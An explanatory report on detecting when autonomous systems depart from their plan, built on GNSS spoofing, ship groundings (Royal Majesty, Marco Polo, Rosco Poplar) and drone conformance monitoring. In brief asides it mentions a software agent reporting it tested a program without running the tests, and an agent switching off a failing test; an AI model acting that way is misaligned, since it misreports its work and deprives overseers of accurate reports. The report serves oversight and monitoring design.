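# Detecting when an autonomous system departs from its route or task

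## What a monitor compares: the plan, the report and the actual state

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include uncrewed ships, drones, driverless cars, planetary rovers and software agents, which are programs that choose their own steps in a job such as repairing code. People remain responsible for what these systems do, so somebody usually supervises them, often from far away. Part of the supervisor's job is to notice when a system no longer does what its operators sent it to do. A ship, for example, may have left its route, or it may be on its route but no longer doing the work it was sent to do.

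The supervisor seldom sees the system itself. A captain on the bridge can look out of the window and feel the ship turn, but an operator ashore relies on telemetry, the measurements and status messages that the system sends about itself. Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu's *Situational Awareness in Autonomous Shipping Ship Domain in Remote MASS Operation* lists fourteen sources that can inform the shore operator about an uncrewed ship, including radar, cameras, a microphone and a thermometer. All fourteen are aboard the ship, and software merges their data before a person sees them.

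Much of the evidence on this subject comes from ships, and shipping now has international rules related to it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and is not mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). IMO expects a mandatory version to come into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*).

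### Three things and the comparisons between them

The mission plan is the route, timing and tasks that people set before or during an operation. Mission limits are the bounds within which the system may change the plan without asking. Under the MASS Code, an autonomous navigation system should follow the planned route "within the predefined limits of allowable deviation" and alert the master when conditions call for leaving the voyage plan. A human master should always be responsible for the ship, wherever that person is. The system should not be able to use a changed plan until the master approves it.

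The report is the position, speed, heading and task status shown in the telemetry. The actual state is where the system really is and what it is doing. Nobody has direct access to the actual state, so operators rely on evidence about it, some of it much better than the rest.

Comparing the report with the plan is easy, and ships do it automatically with ECDIS, the electronic chart display on the bridge, which plots the position from the ship's navigation sensors on an official chart. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022), the mariner should be able to set a limit on cross-track error, the sideways distance between the ship and its planned line, beyond which an off-track alarm goes off. Because the alarm uses the reported position, it catches a signalled departure, one that shows in the system's own report. It misses a silent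 departure, in which the ship is off its line while the reported position is on it. The 2023 grounding of the ferry Marco Polo off Sweden suggests that silent departures happen in practice.

Detecting a silent departure requires independent evidence, which would stay correct even if the system's own sensors, software or data link failed. A radar on shore can provide it. An operator can compare this evidence with the plan to see whether the system has departed from it, which is the most pressing question. Comparing it with the system's report is almost as useful, because it shows whether to keep trusting the rest of the telemetry.

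Outside evidence has errors too, and is often intermittent. When it disagrees with the report, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. Some evidence is also only partly independent of the vessel's own systems. An echo sounder, which measures the depth of water under the hull, keeps working when satellite navigation fails, but its readings reach the shore through the same onboard computers and radio link as the vessel's other data.

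### How a vehicle fixes its position

Most position data comes from satellite navigation (GNSS), which includes the American GPS. A receiver times radio signals from several satellites, turns the times into distances and solves for the position and clock setting that fit them all. Each fix is calculated independently, so errors do not accumulate over a voyage. But the signals are weak when they arrive, and the civil ones are easy to copy. Bhatti and Humphreys note in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civil signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated, and that public documents specify their format.

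Jamming drowns out satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, so that the receiver gives a wrong position, or the right position at the wrong time. According to the UK Hydrographic Office (2025), a complete loss of signal is usually easy to notice, but spoofing is often harder to detect, and weak jamming can distort a position slightly in a way that resembles spoofing. The marine contractors' association IMCA, in *GNSS jamming and spoofing* (2026), calls disruption routine in certain regions and lists the Baltic, the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean, the Red Sea and the Arabian Gulf among the affected waters.

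The other instruments measure motion or direction. A gyrocompass finds north from the Earth's rotation. It uses latitude and speed for a small correction, but Bhatti and Humphreys calculate that outside the polar regions a position error of tens of kilometres would change its reading by only about a degree. A satellite compass works out heading from two GNSS receivers mounted a short distance apart, so it fails when they do. The speed log measures speed through the water by bouncing sound off particles in it. In a current, this differs from speed over the ground. Inertial sensors measure turning and acceleration without an outside signal. A computer calculates position from these measurements by adding up small changes over time, so small errors accumulate too.

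In dead reckoning, the navigator or software starts from the last known position and advances it by heading, speed and elapsed time. *Dead Reckoning*, a chapter of the handbook *The American Practical Navigator*, explains that the method ignores steering error, compass error, wind and current. If a boat heads due east at 2 metres per second through water moving south at a quarter of a metre per second, dead reckoning correctly places it 2,400 metres east of its start after twenty minutes, but does not show that it has drifted 300 metres south of its line.

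Navigators call the direction of this sideways push "set" and its speed "drift", and correct for both when they can estimate them. They usually estimate them by comparing the dead-reckoned position with a GNSS fix, so the corrected position partly depends on GNSS.

Several displays can agree and still be wrong if they depend on the same input, called a common source. AIS is the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Under the rule in IMO's *AIS transponders*, it must be carried by all passenger ships, all ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, and cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards on domestic ones. The broadcast position comes from the ship's own sensors (Eriksson and Jeon, *How AIS works and what it does*), so an AIS map that shows a ship on its route only repeats the ship's own report. *GNSS disruption at sea*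 (Arora, 2026) traces GNSS data into ECDIS, AIS, the radar overlay and the autopilot, so one GNSS fault can mislead them all. A spare GNSS receiver doesn't help against spoofing, since it picks up the same false signals.

Crews have instruments that don't rely on satellites, such as the echo sounder and radar, which measures the range and bearing of a coastline or another vessel. But Shaw (2025), in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*, observes that mariners find the chart display's precise picture compelling even when they already suspect a GNSS error.

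### From the vehicle to the remote operations centre

People supervise uncrewed systems, and control them if needed, from a remote operations centre. An onboard computer collects telemetry and packs it into messages, a router sends these to the centre over a mobile network or satellite link, and software ashore unpacks them and draws the displays. Each stage takes time and can drop data.

Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025), in *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, measured network delay and data loss in a harbour, using a test vessel with four cameras. Remote-control requests took about 280 milliseconds on average over one operator's 5G network and 625 milliseconds over another operator's older LTE network. The LTE link failed when the researchers connected a second control station. Average video data loss was 3 to 5 per cent on 5G and 15 to 24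 per cent on LTE. Signal quality dropped near cranes and dry docks. The study covered one harbour and two networks, so its figures are a poor guide to satellite links on the open sea, but they give the order of magnitude.

Delays of this size hardly matter for checking position, because a boat moving at 2 metres per second covers little more than a metre in 625 milliseconds. Gaps in reporting matter far more. In a five-minute outage the same boat travels 600 metres, and a chart that still shows the last received position can look current. The display can avoid this by showing when the ship took each measurement and how old it now is. However, the ship's clock often takes its time from GNSS, so a GNSS fault can make those times wrong too.

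Under the MASS Code, remote operators should know the state of their connection to the ship, and the system should monitor the link's performance against set requirements. A ship that loses its link should, if necessary, enter a fallback state, a predefined condition such as holding position. OECI, a University of Rhode Island ocean programme, likewise describes automated routines that take over when communications fail. The Code also calls for protection of transmitted data and proof that they come from an authorised sender. These measures guard against someone altering messages on the way, but not against a false position that the ship itself measured and sent correctly.

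### Why a vehicle leaves its plan

A departure is a difference between what the system does and what its plan and limits allow, so some changes of course are not departures. A ship that turns to avoid another vessel, in keeping with the collision regulations, has not departed if it stays inside its mission limits, even though its track bends away from the planned line. An operator who treats every change of course as a departure will soon have too many to review.

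Faults such as a jammed rudder, a broken sensor or a software error are the usual cause of departures. Under the MASS Code, the ship should notify its operators when it enters a fallback state, but this covers only the faults its software recognises. A sensor stuck at a plausible value may trigger no notice.

A vehicle can also be wrong about its surroundings even when all its parts are working. Its chart may not show a new sandbank, or its cameras and software may classify a moored barge as open water. It then carries out a manoeuvre that would be sensible if its information were correct, and its telemetry shows everything as normal.

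Deliberate deception differs from all of these because someone chooses the error. Bhatti and Humphreys write that "fraud is different from faults." Backup systems mostly guard against accidental errors, which would match the plan only by chance, whereas an attacker can choose false positions that look right. The deceiver may be on board. The UK Hydrographic Office mentions vessels that falsify their own position to hide visits near sanctioned locations.

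The last kind of departure is a failure to act, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up on the chart. The ship may not slow for fog, or it may run its whole route with the sonar switched off. A software agent may report that it has tested a program when it never ran the tests. Even a perfect position check would miss these failures, so a monitor needs a separate comparison for the task.

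### A survey boat in four cases

In this example with invented numbers, a small uncrewed boat has to map the seabed along a straight line running due east. Its mission limits let it stray 20 metres to either side, or 100 metres if it is avoiding another vessel and reports this. The autopilot steers by the GNSS position. A harbour radar can locate the boat to within about 15 metres without using anything the boat transmits.

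| Case | Reported position | Position by radar | Report against plan | Report against radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 4 m north of the line | 6 m south | Within limits | Agree, given the radar's accuracy |
| Report off plan | 60 m north | 55 m north | Off the line | Agree |
| Report on plan, boat off it | 2 m north | 148 m south | Within limits | 150 m apart |
| All differ | 60 m north | 90 m south | Off the line | 150 m apart |

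When the boat's planned, reported and actual positions agree, the operator doesn't need to correct its course, though its sonar may still be recording nothing.

When the boat reports a position off its plan and radar confirms it, the operator knows where the boat is and only has to find out why. If the telemetry also shows a fishing vessel ahead and an avoidance manoeuvre, the boat is within its limits. Otherwise, being 60 metres off plan is a departure that the boat has reported.

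A boat can be off its planned line while its reported position is on it, even though its autopilot is steering correctly. Suppose a spoofer shifts the GNSS position 150 metres north. At first the boat is still on its line but the reported position is not, and the off-track alarm may sound. The autopilot then steers south until the reported error is gone. The alarm clears, and the boat settles about 150 metres south of its line. Any autopilot that steers by the reported position will do this, so a false position often comes with a report that closely matches the plan. An operator who saw the alarm come and go might well log it as a glitch.

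The case in which all three differ is the worst, because part of the difference has an innocent explanation. The GNSS position is still 150 metres out, and the boat, by its own reckoning, is also steering 60 metres north of its line to pass a fishing vessel. The operator sees a signalled departure with a good reason behind it and may look no further. If the operator does make the obvious correction and orders the boat 60 metres south, the reported position returns to the line, but the real boat moves from 90 metres south of the line to 150.

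## Three ships whose displays showed them on course when they were not

In 1995, 2022 and 2023, three large ships strayed far from their routes while their bridge displays showed them on course, like the survey boat that settles 150 metres south of its line while its chart shows it on track. Two ran aground, and the other missed a reef by less than 200 metres. Accident investigators in the United States, Australia and Sweden later worked out what the instruments showed and what the officers did, often to the minute.

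The crews on the bridge missed these errors, so remote supervisors, who have less information, can probably miss them too. These cases don't show how often such errors happen, because investigators mostly study voyages that ended badly or nearly did.

Distances at sea are in nautical miles (1,852 metres each), and speeds are in knots, or nautical miles per hour.

### Royal Majesty, June 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the trouble began about 52 minutes after departure, when the GPS receiver lost the satellites because its antenna cable had pulled too far out of its connection. The cable ran across the roof of the bridge, where anyone walking could trip over it.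 The NTSB could not establish what had loosened it.

The cruise line had set up this receiver to switch to dead reckoning when it had no satellite data, so from then on it calculated the ship's position from the gyrocompass and speed log alone. When it switched, it chirped for one second, and its screen, about 8 by 9 centimetres, showed SOL (no valid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning). It also marked its outgoing data as invalid and closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver stood in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch was unlikely to hear the chirp or read the screen.

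The autopilot came from a different manufacturer than the GPS receiver, and its engineers had not programmed it to read the "invalid" mark, which could have stopped the error from spreading. They expected a receiver without satellites to send blank fields or a frozen position. The receiver also kept sending the code that identified it as a GPS device, so the autopilot treated every estimate as a satellite fix and steered to keep the estimates on the planned line.

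The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded an alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. While the receiver had satellites, the two positions were independent. Without them, both came from the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they stayed together however far the ship drifted, and the alarm never sounded. The officers probably found this reassuring, since earlier GPS trouble had usually set the alarm off.

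Meanwhile, a wind of about 16 knots from the east-north-east was pushing the ship towards the shoals off Nantucket. The NTSB estimated that the current raised by such a wind could carry a ship about 8 nautical miles in 24 hours, and the wind also pushed on the tall superstructure. The error grew by only about half a nautical mile an hour on average, but over some 33 hours it reached about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres).

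The master required his officers to plot the position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plotted positions matched the display even when it was wrong. The ship also had a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land, and this receiver showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them, because regular comparison should have exposed the growing gap. The autopilot received both positions but used only the one the crew had selected. An alarm that sounded when the two positions differed too much might have prevented the accident.

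An automatic logger at the back of the bridge took its course and speed from the GPS receiver. Nobody seems to have noticed that, from the first afternoon, it printed courses alternating between 197° and 000° and a constant speed of 12.7 knots while the ship was steering about 336°.

The crew had many chances to find the error on the last evening. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and at about 18:45 an echo appeared on the radar where and when he expected it. The echo probably came from another buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes, but glare from the setting sun prevented him from checking by eye. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead.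 The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action.

The ship's echo sounder could have warned him too. Officers normally set its alarm to go off when there is less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage it was still at 0, the harbour setting. If it had been set to 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

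The crew of a fishing boat also noticed that the Royal Majesty was somewhere large cruise ships seldom went. At 20:42 they radioed to warn it, addressing their call to the cruise ship at its true coordinates. Those coordinates were about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, so the call would have sounded to him as if it were meant for another ship. It also did not sound urgent, and the NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not respond.

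At 22:25 the Royal Majesty ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

### Marco Polo, October 2023

The Marco Polo, a 150-metre ferry, left Trelleborg in southern Sweden late on 21 October 2023, bound for Karlshamn with 75 people aboard. It had two GPS receivers. The older one supplied positions to the electronic chart display (ECDIS) and both radars, and the other was connected directly to the AIS transmitter. A switch at the chart table let the crew choose which receiver supplied the displays.

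SHK's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the final report of the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, states that the older receiver's date jumped back to March 2004 at 01:59:59. GPS receivers of that generation keep the date with a week counter that restarts after 1,024 weeks, or nearly 20 years, and need updated software to handle the restart. The manufacturer had an update, but the manuals did not mention it, so neither the crew nor the company knew the receiver needed one. The chart display and the radars rejected the receiver's position signal.

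Rejecting the signal was sensible, but the chart display then switched to dead reckoning and plotted its estimated position in place of the GPS position. An alarm sounded, and after the crew acknowledged it, the remaining signs were yellow markings and the small label "Auto Manual DR" in a sidebar. One radar also switched to dead reckoning and showed its position in red digits above the words "Dead Reckoned". The other radar left its position box empty.

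The fault came just as the watch changed. The second officer, who was leaving, knew the receiver had lost its position and saw that the other receiver was working, but he assumed his relief knew what to do. The third officer, on his first voyage along this route, heard from a seaman that one radar had no position. He saw nothing wrong on the screens he was using and concluded that the problem affected only that radar. The alarms kept returning for ten minutes, and the crew acknowledged all of them, but nobody switched to the working receiver. The radar with the empty box was the only one of the three screens that did not show a doubtful position, but the crew thought it was broken and restarted it four times.

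At about 03:00 the ship turned north and steered a heading of 010°. The chart display showed a drift of 2° to starboard, which put the ship's track at about 012°, close to the 013° in the voyage plan. The ship was actually drifting 2° to 3° to port, so its real track was 007° to 008°. The display based its estimate partly on the earlier effect of currents, so it had probably carried forward a drift that no longer applied. The officer was correcting to port for this nonexistent starboard drift, which made the steering worse as well.

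The displayed track and the real one therefore differed by 4° to 5°. SHK gives the ship's speed just before the first grounding as 17 knots. At that speed, it would have covered about 35 nautical miles between 03:00 and 05:05. The sideways error is the distance travelled multiplied by the sine of the angle:

- with a 4° difference, 35 × 0.070 = about 2.4 nautical miles
- with a 5° difference, 35 × 0.087 = about 3.1 nautical miles

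This is a rough figure, since it assumes constant speed and drift and ignores any error from the hour before the turn. The ship was meant to pass 0.8 nautical miles east of the island of Hanö, but at 05:05 it was west of it, in the sound between the island and the mainland. The error in the dead reckoning is large enough to explain this, although it was less than a tenth of the distance travelled.

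Fog had reduced visibility on Hanö to under 200 metres. Radar would still have shown the island, which rises 58 metres above the sea. A recording of one of the ship's radar displays shows land on both sides at 05:02. The echo sounder had been off since Trelleborg.

At 05:13 the ship slid over a shoal. It shook for about 20 seconds, and its speed fell from 17 knots to 9 before recovering. The master came to the bridge and looked at the chart display, which showed the ship on its planned route. The crew logged the vibrations at a position north-east of Hanö and discussed whether they had run over something. The master then ordered a heading of 345°, intending to steer for the harbour channel. From the ship's real position, that heading led towards another shoal, and at 05:24 the ship ran aground and stuck.

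The chart display now showed the ship drifting east at half a knot in 30 metres of water. The master called for more speed, and when the ship did not move, he concluded that it had lost propulsion and asked the company for tugs. Almost an hour and a half after the second grounding, people ashore told him where the ship was. An organisation that advises on tanker spills estimated that 49 to 81 cubic metres of heavy fuel oil leaked.

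### Rosco Poplar, May 2022

In the early hours of 4 May 2022, the Rosco Poplar, a 225-metre bulk carrier, was crossing the Great Barrier Reef on its way to load coal in Queensland. It had a pilot aboard, a local navigator who guides ships through difficult waters. He had piloted ships through this channel, Hydrographers Passage, 1,684 times.

The ship had three GPS receivers, but a selector switch passed on the output of only one at a time. That receiver supplied both chart displays, both radars and the AIS transmitter, so the other two could help only if somebody knew that it had failed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar* (2024) notes that this arrangement met international requirements.

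The selected receiver began sending false positions between 02:18 and 02:35, probably because of a fault in its antenna unit, and gave no warning. GPS receivers send an accuracy figure with each position, based on how well the satellites in view are spread across the sky. Lower is better, and on this ship anything above 4 set off an alert. Earlier in the night the figure had varied between 1 and 7. At 02:17:40 it dropped to 1 and stayed there for almost 55 minutes. In hindsight, the unchanging figure was suspicious, but the alert responded only to high values.

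By 02:52 the displayed position was 1,000 metres from the real one, and by 03:11 it was 1,704 metres away, so the gap grew by about 37 metres a minute.

The pilot steered by the displayed position, much as the autopilot does in the survey boat example. He assumed that a strong tidal stream was pushing the ship sideways, although the predicted stream ran almost directly against the ship. Between 02:46 and 03:07 he ordered headings from 190° to 202° to keep the displayed position on its planned line of 202°. The displayed position stayed on the line while the ship moved along a track of about 195°, towards Bond Reef.

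The pilot's portable unit, which has its own GPS receiver and shows the ship's position on a tablet, did not reveal the error. He had connected it to the ship's AIS socket and believed that it still used its own receiver. The recorded data contain the same positions as the ship's system, so the unit was evidently showing the ship's wrong positions. The software had an optional alarm for any difference of more than 100 metres between the unit's own position and the ship's. The ATSB could not recover the pilot's settings, but thought that the alarm might have alerted him if it had been on.

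The other check came at 03:01, when the second mate tested the ship's position against a lighthouse. An officer normally measures the distance and direction of a charted object by radar or by eye, then plots the ship's position from them. The second mate instead took both from the chart display, which had calculated them from the false position, so the result was bound to match. The check put the ship on its planned track when the ship was about 1,300 metres off it.

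Better evidence was available on the radar, which showed another ship, the Camellia Island, about 6 miles ahead. Radar measures another ship's position relative to one's own, while AIS gives its latitude and longitude, so an error in one's own position separates the radar echo from the AIS symbol on the screen. The two coincided at 02:18 but had moved apart by 02:35, and the gap kept growing. Nobody noticed, partly because the second mate had spent the previous half hour typing the planned route into the radars at the pilot's request.

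The master noticed that the radar and chart displays disagreed about the ship's heading, and he discussed it with the second mate in Mandarin for about 20 minutes without telling the pilot. He also saw a flashing white light move from the port bow until it was almost dead ahead. He didn't know the area and assumed the light was not the beacon on Bond Reef.

At 03:11 the pilot noticed that the lighthouse on Little Bugatti Reef, which shows white over safe water and red over dangerous water, was showing red. He ordered a turn to starboard. The ship had been in the red sector since about 02:56. About a minute after his order, the GPS signal failed completely and alarms sounded. After 36 seconds the signal came back with the correct position, and the ship's symbol jumped 1,704 metres east to a point about 185 metres from the reef's beacon. Ships normally pass about 1,500 metres away. The ATSB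 could not establish whether the receiver had reset itself or someone on the bridge had corrected it.

### What the displays had in common

| | Royal Majesty | Marco Polo | Rosco Poplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the chart display | Dead reckoning by the GPS receiver | Dead reckoning by the chart display | False fixes from one GPS receiver |
| Time until someone recognised the error | About 33 hours | Almost 5 hours | 37 to 53 minutes |
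| Size of the error | 17 nautical miles | Roughly 2.5 to 3 nautical miles off Hanö | 0.92 nautical miles |
| Checks that shared the error | Alarm comparing two dead-reckoned positions; hourly plots copied from GPS | Master's look at the chart display | Pilot's portable unit; 03:01 position check |
| Better evidence on board | Loran-C, echo sounder, lookouts' reports | Second GPS receiver, radar picture, echo sounder | Two other GPS receivers, radar picture, lighthouse |

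On the Royal Majesty and the Marco Polo, the chart displays looked much the same when positions were estimated by dead reckoning as they had with satellite fixes. Dead reckoning is a sound fallback, but its errors build up. Both ships had a label showing the change, but it was small, and on the Royal Majesty it was in another room. The Rosco Poplar's crew had no such label, because the false positions came with a good accuracy figure.

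The errors also grew slowly, at between half a knot and one and a half knots, which is less than walking pace. Most of the time there was no sudden jump to notice. None of the errors was deliberate, but someone sending false satellite signals could choose how fast the error grows.

The Rosco Poplar is the clearest example of a common source because one receiver fed every display, the AIS broadcast and the pilot's tablet. Tracing each display back to its sensor can reveal a shared source beforehand. After the accidents, both the Rosco Poplar and the Marco Polo got new GPS receivers. The Marco Polo's now switch over automatically when one fails. Automatic switchover would have dealt with the date fault, but probably not with a failure like the Rosco Poplar's, where the receiver's output looked valid. To detect that kind of failure, the system has to compare two receivers and sound an alarm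 when they differ, which the ATSB says most modern chart displays can do.

The checks on all three ships looked like good practice. The officers plotted positions every hour, set an alarm to compare two positions, or tested the position against a lighthouse. But each check would have given the same result wherever the ship was, so passing it was not evidence that the ship was on course. Asking what a check would have shown if the reported position had been wrong can help reveal this flaw.

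People on all three bridges had independent evidence that their ship was off course, but they repeatedly explained it away. The Royal Majesty's second officer supposed that the radar had failed to pick up a buoy. The Marco Polo's master took a ship stuck on a shoal for one with a propulsion problem, and the Rosco Poplar's master decided that the light ahead must be some other light. The NTSB thought that the map display's detailed, convincing picture had biased the Royal Majesty's officers, and wrote that they were "sailing the map display". None of these explanations was absurd on its own, but a person who already trusts the position will tend to look for a reason to dismiss whatever contradicts it, so having independent evidence on the bridge was not enough.

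### Two observers on shore

Shore staff followed both the Rosco Poplar and the Marco Polo by AIS. The data the Australian operator received contained the ship's own error, while the Swedish operator had better data than the ship's master.

The Great Barrier Reef has a vessel traffic service, a shore centre that monitors ships and advises them by radio. Its software follows ships mainly by AIS and alerts the operator when one leaves its route or approaches shallow water. For most of an hour the software received false positions from the Rosco Poplar that were close to the planned track, so the operator had no reason to worry. At 03:13 the ship's reported position jumped to the edge of Bond Reef, and the software raised several alerts, including one for a possible grounding. It also showed several dead-reckoned positions for the ship. The operator took all this for a software fault and, because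 the position was now moving away from the reef, decided not to call the ship.

From about 03:21 the operator rang colleagues, whose answers seemed to confirm that the system was at fault. The operator began calling the ship at 03:30 and got through at 03:36, 23 minutes after the alert. The operator had doubted the ship's reported position just when it became correct. The delay did no harm, because the ship had already passed the closest point, but the ATSB says that when an alert could be real, checking with the crew is always the safest and most efficient response.

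The operator had no radar to check against. The service once had five radar stations but had closed four of them by June 2017, because AIS had proved reliable enough. The closures made no difference here, since the nearest closed station was almost 70 miles away and had a range of 36 miles. But they show how people can come to remove the means of checking a reporting system because it has been reliable.

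Hanö Bay had no traffic service, and such services cover only about 10 per cent of Sweden's coast. The Marco Polo's AIS transmitter used the second GPS receiver, which did not have the date fault, so the ship broadcast its true position throughout the night. Anyone comparing its AIS track with its planned route could have seen it edge west for two hours before it reached the rocks, but nobody was responsible for doing so.

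The master called Sweden's Joint Rescue Coordination Centre at 06:24, an hour after the second grounding, and reported that the ship was drifting without propulsion. During the call the operator looked up the ship's AIS track, which ran along the landward side of Hanö into shallow water and stopped there. The operator told the master that the ship appeared to be on a shoal and urged him to check his position. The master replied that his chart display showed 30 metres of water, that the water was too deep to anchor, and that everything was under control.

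The centre did not accept this, even though the master was on board. It judged that the ship was aground and began calling out rescue units at 06:31, before the conversation had ended. Its staff also checked the ship's position in two other systems, including MarineTraffic, a website that maps AIS signals. These probably showed the same broadcasts, so they could rule out a fault in the centre's own system but not one on the ship. The master's own report was better evidence, because a ship that might have hit something, with water in its tanks and a spill around it, was more likely to be aground than drifting in deep water.

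On the first call, the master answered a question about his position by reading from the display. At 06:49 the centre called back and asked him to check the ship's position on a paper chart. When he checked it another way, he realised that the display was giving a false position.

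## Before the mission: expected behaviour, limits and independent sources

The officers on all three ships had better evidence than the display they trusted, but to use it, somebody had to ask the right question in the middle of a watch. The operators of an uncrewed system can work out much of what to ask before it leaves. They can write the plan as a set of expectations to check against the telemetry, and they can trace every display and check back to its inputs to find out which ones could contradict the others.

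### Turning the plan into tests

A line on a chart gives an operator little to check a report against, because a boat can be on the line at the wrong time or with its sonar off. The table below gives a fuller plan for the survey boat, again with invented numbers. The boat's line is 2,400 metres long, which takes twenty minutes at 2 metres per second.

| Expectation | Value for the survey boat | What counts as a departure |
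|---|---|---|
| Waypoints and times | Start of line at 10:00, end at 10:20 | More than 2 minutes early or late |
| Corridor | 20 m either side of the line | Position outside it |
| Speed | 1.7 to 2.3 m/s | Outside the band for more than a minute |
| Energy | 80 to 120 watt-hours for the line | Use outside the band |
| Task | Sonar on by 10:00, soundings along the whole line by 10:20 | No new soundings for 30 seconds |
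| Silence | Up to 60 seconds while passing the cranes at about 10:08 | A longer gap, or a gap elsewhere |
| Permitted changes | Up to 100 m off the line to pass another vessel, with a report | A larger change, or one without a report |

Several of these tests overlap on purpose. A boat that averages 1.75 metres per second stays inside the speed band all the way but reaches the end of the line almost three minutes late, so it fails the time test.

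The energy band is a rough check on speed that doesn't use GNSS. The power needed to push a hull rises roughly with the cube of its speed through the water, so a boat that draws 300 watts at 2 metres per second needs about 38 watts at 1 metre per second. If it reports 2 metres per second while drawing about 38 watts, either the speed reading is false or the battery meter is faulty. High energy use can have other causes, such as weed on the propeller.

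The plan should include expected gaps in telemetry because they are normal in some places. Bokern and colleagues found weak signals near cranes and dry docks, and a satellite in low orbit is out of view of any one ground station for most of each orbit. If operators know when and where to expect a gap, they can ignore it there and treat the same gap in open water as a reason to act.

Permitted changes need the most care, because an entry that only allows the boat to "deviate when necessary" can excuse almost any deviation and gives the operator nothing to check. A useful entry gives the trigger (another vessel within 300 metres), the maximum deviation and duration, and the message the boat must send. The operator can then look for the other vessel on the harbour radar.

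The same approach works for tasks without a route. For a software agent that repairs code, the corridor might be the folders it may edit, and the permitted changes might include installing a missing library but not switching off a failing test.

### Choosing a corridor width

A corridor has to be wide enough that normal wandering doesn't set off the alarm, and narrow enough that the operator still has time to act when the boat leaves it.

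Normal wandering has three parts. The stored path may differ slightly from the one the planner intended, the autopilot doesn't hold the path exactly, and the position has an error of its own. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), a drone standard usually known as F3548, combines them into a total system error. If the three are independent, their standard deviations add as squares. With 1 metre for the path, 8 for the steering and 3 for GNSS, the total is:

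√(1² + 8² + 3²) = √74 = about 8.6 metres

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the boat stays within 1.96 standard deviations, or about 17 metres, of its line 95 per cent of the time. A much narrower corridor would produce constant alarms.

The upper bound depends on the nearest hazard:

widest corridor = distance to hazard − position error − (speed × time to intervene)

The worst case is a boat that turns straight towards the hazard. Suppose a sandbank lies 200 metres south of the line. The last report may be 10 seconds old, the software waits 20 seconds for further reports before sounding the alarm, the operator takes 30 seconds to understand the alarm and send a stop command, and the boat takes 5 seconds to stop. In those 65 seconds the boat covers 130 metres. With 10 metres for position error, the corridor can extend up to 60 metres south of the line. Any width between 17 and 60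 metres would work, and 20 metres gives the operator an early warning.

This calculation also exposes a mistake in the boat's mission limits, which let it stray 100 metres to avoid another vessel. That is fine to the north, where the water is clear, but the limit to the south should be 60 metres.

If the sandbank were only 150 metres away, the upper bound would be 10 metres, less than the 17 metres the boat needs for normal wandering. No corridor would work, and the planner would have to change something else. Slowing the boat to 1 metre per second would raise the upper bound to 75 metres. The boat could also stop itself at the boundary, which would remove the operator's 30-second delay, but it would rely on the same position estimate, which may be wrong.

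Operators can also gain time by keeping further from other traffic. Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu cite data showing that navigators like to keep about 4.5 ship lengths clear ahead and 3.5 behind. They expect remote operators to want more, to make up for what they can't see or feel. This is plausible, but it is based on a general theory of how people weigh losses, not on measurements of remote operators. They also warn that larger clear zones could make traffic lanes too small. Shortening the time to intervene avoids this problem.

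The corridor alarm catches only departures that show up in the boat's reported position. To catch the others, the plan has to set how often somebody compares that position with an independent source. If the boat drifted south at 37 metres a minute, the rate at which the Rosco Poplar's error grew, it would reach the sandbank in about five and a half minutes. Checking against the harbour radar every five minutes could therefore be too late, but checking every two minutes would normally leave time to stop the boat, provided the radar can show a gap of about 30 metres.

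### How the drone rules do it

In aviation, comparing a flight with its plan is called conformance monitoring, and drone regulators have worked it out in more detail than shipping has. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (consolidated version of 22 February 2026) sets the rules, which apply in "U-space", airspace where drones may fly only with the support of certain digital services.

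Before each flight, the drone's operator sends a certified service provider a request that describes the flight as a series of "4D volumes", blocks of airspace that each have a start and end time. If no other authorised flight crosses these volumes, the provider accepts the request and tells the operator the deviation thresholds, which limit how much the drone may stray outside them. An operator who can't stay within the thresholds must ask for a new authorisation. The operator must also prepare contingency measures and make them available to the provider.

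A conformance monitoring service alerts the operator when the drone exceeds its thresholds. The provider must also warn nearby drone operators, other service providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic units. Each member state decides whether to require this service in addition to the four mandatory ones, which cover identification, airspace information, flight authorisation and traffic information.

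The numbers come from the guidance in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for U-space* (2024), published by the EU's aviation safety agency:

- Planned volumes should contain the flight 95 per cent of the time.
- Member states set the thresholds, which add a margin around each volume.
- The provider should confirm a breach when the drone is outside the volume and its margin more than 5 per cent of the time.
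- After detecting a breach, the provider should alert the operator within 5 seconds in 99 per cent of cases.

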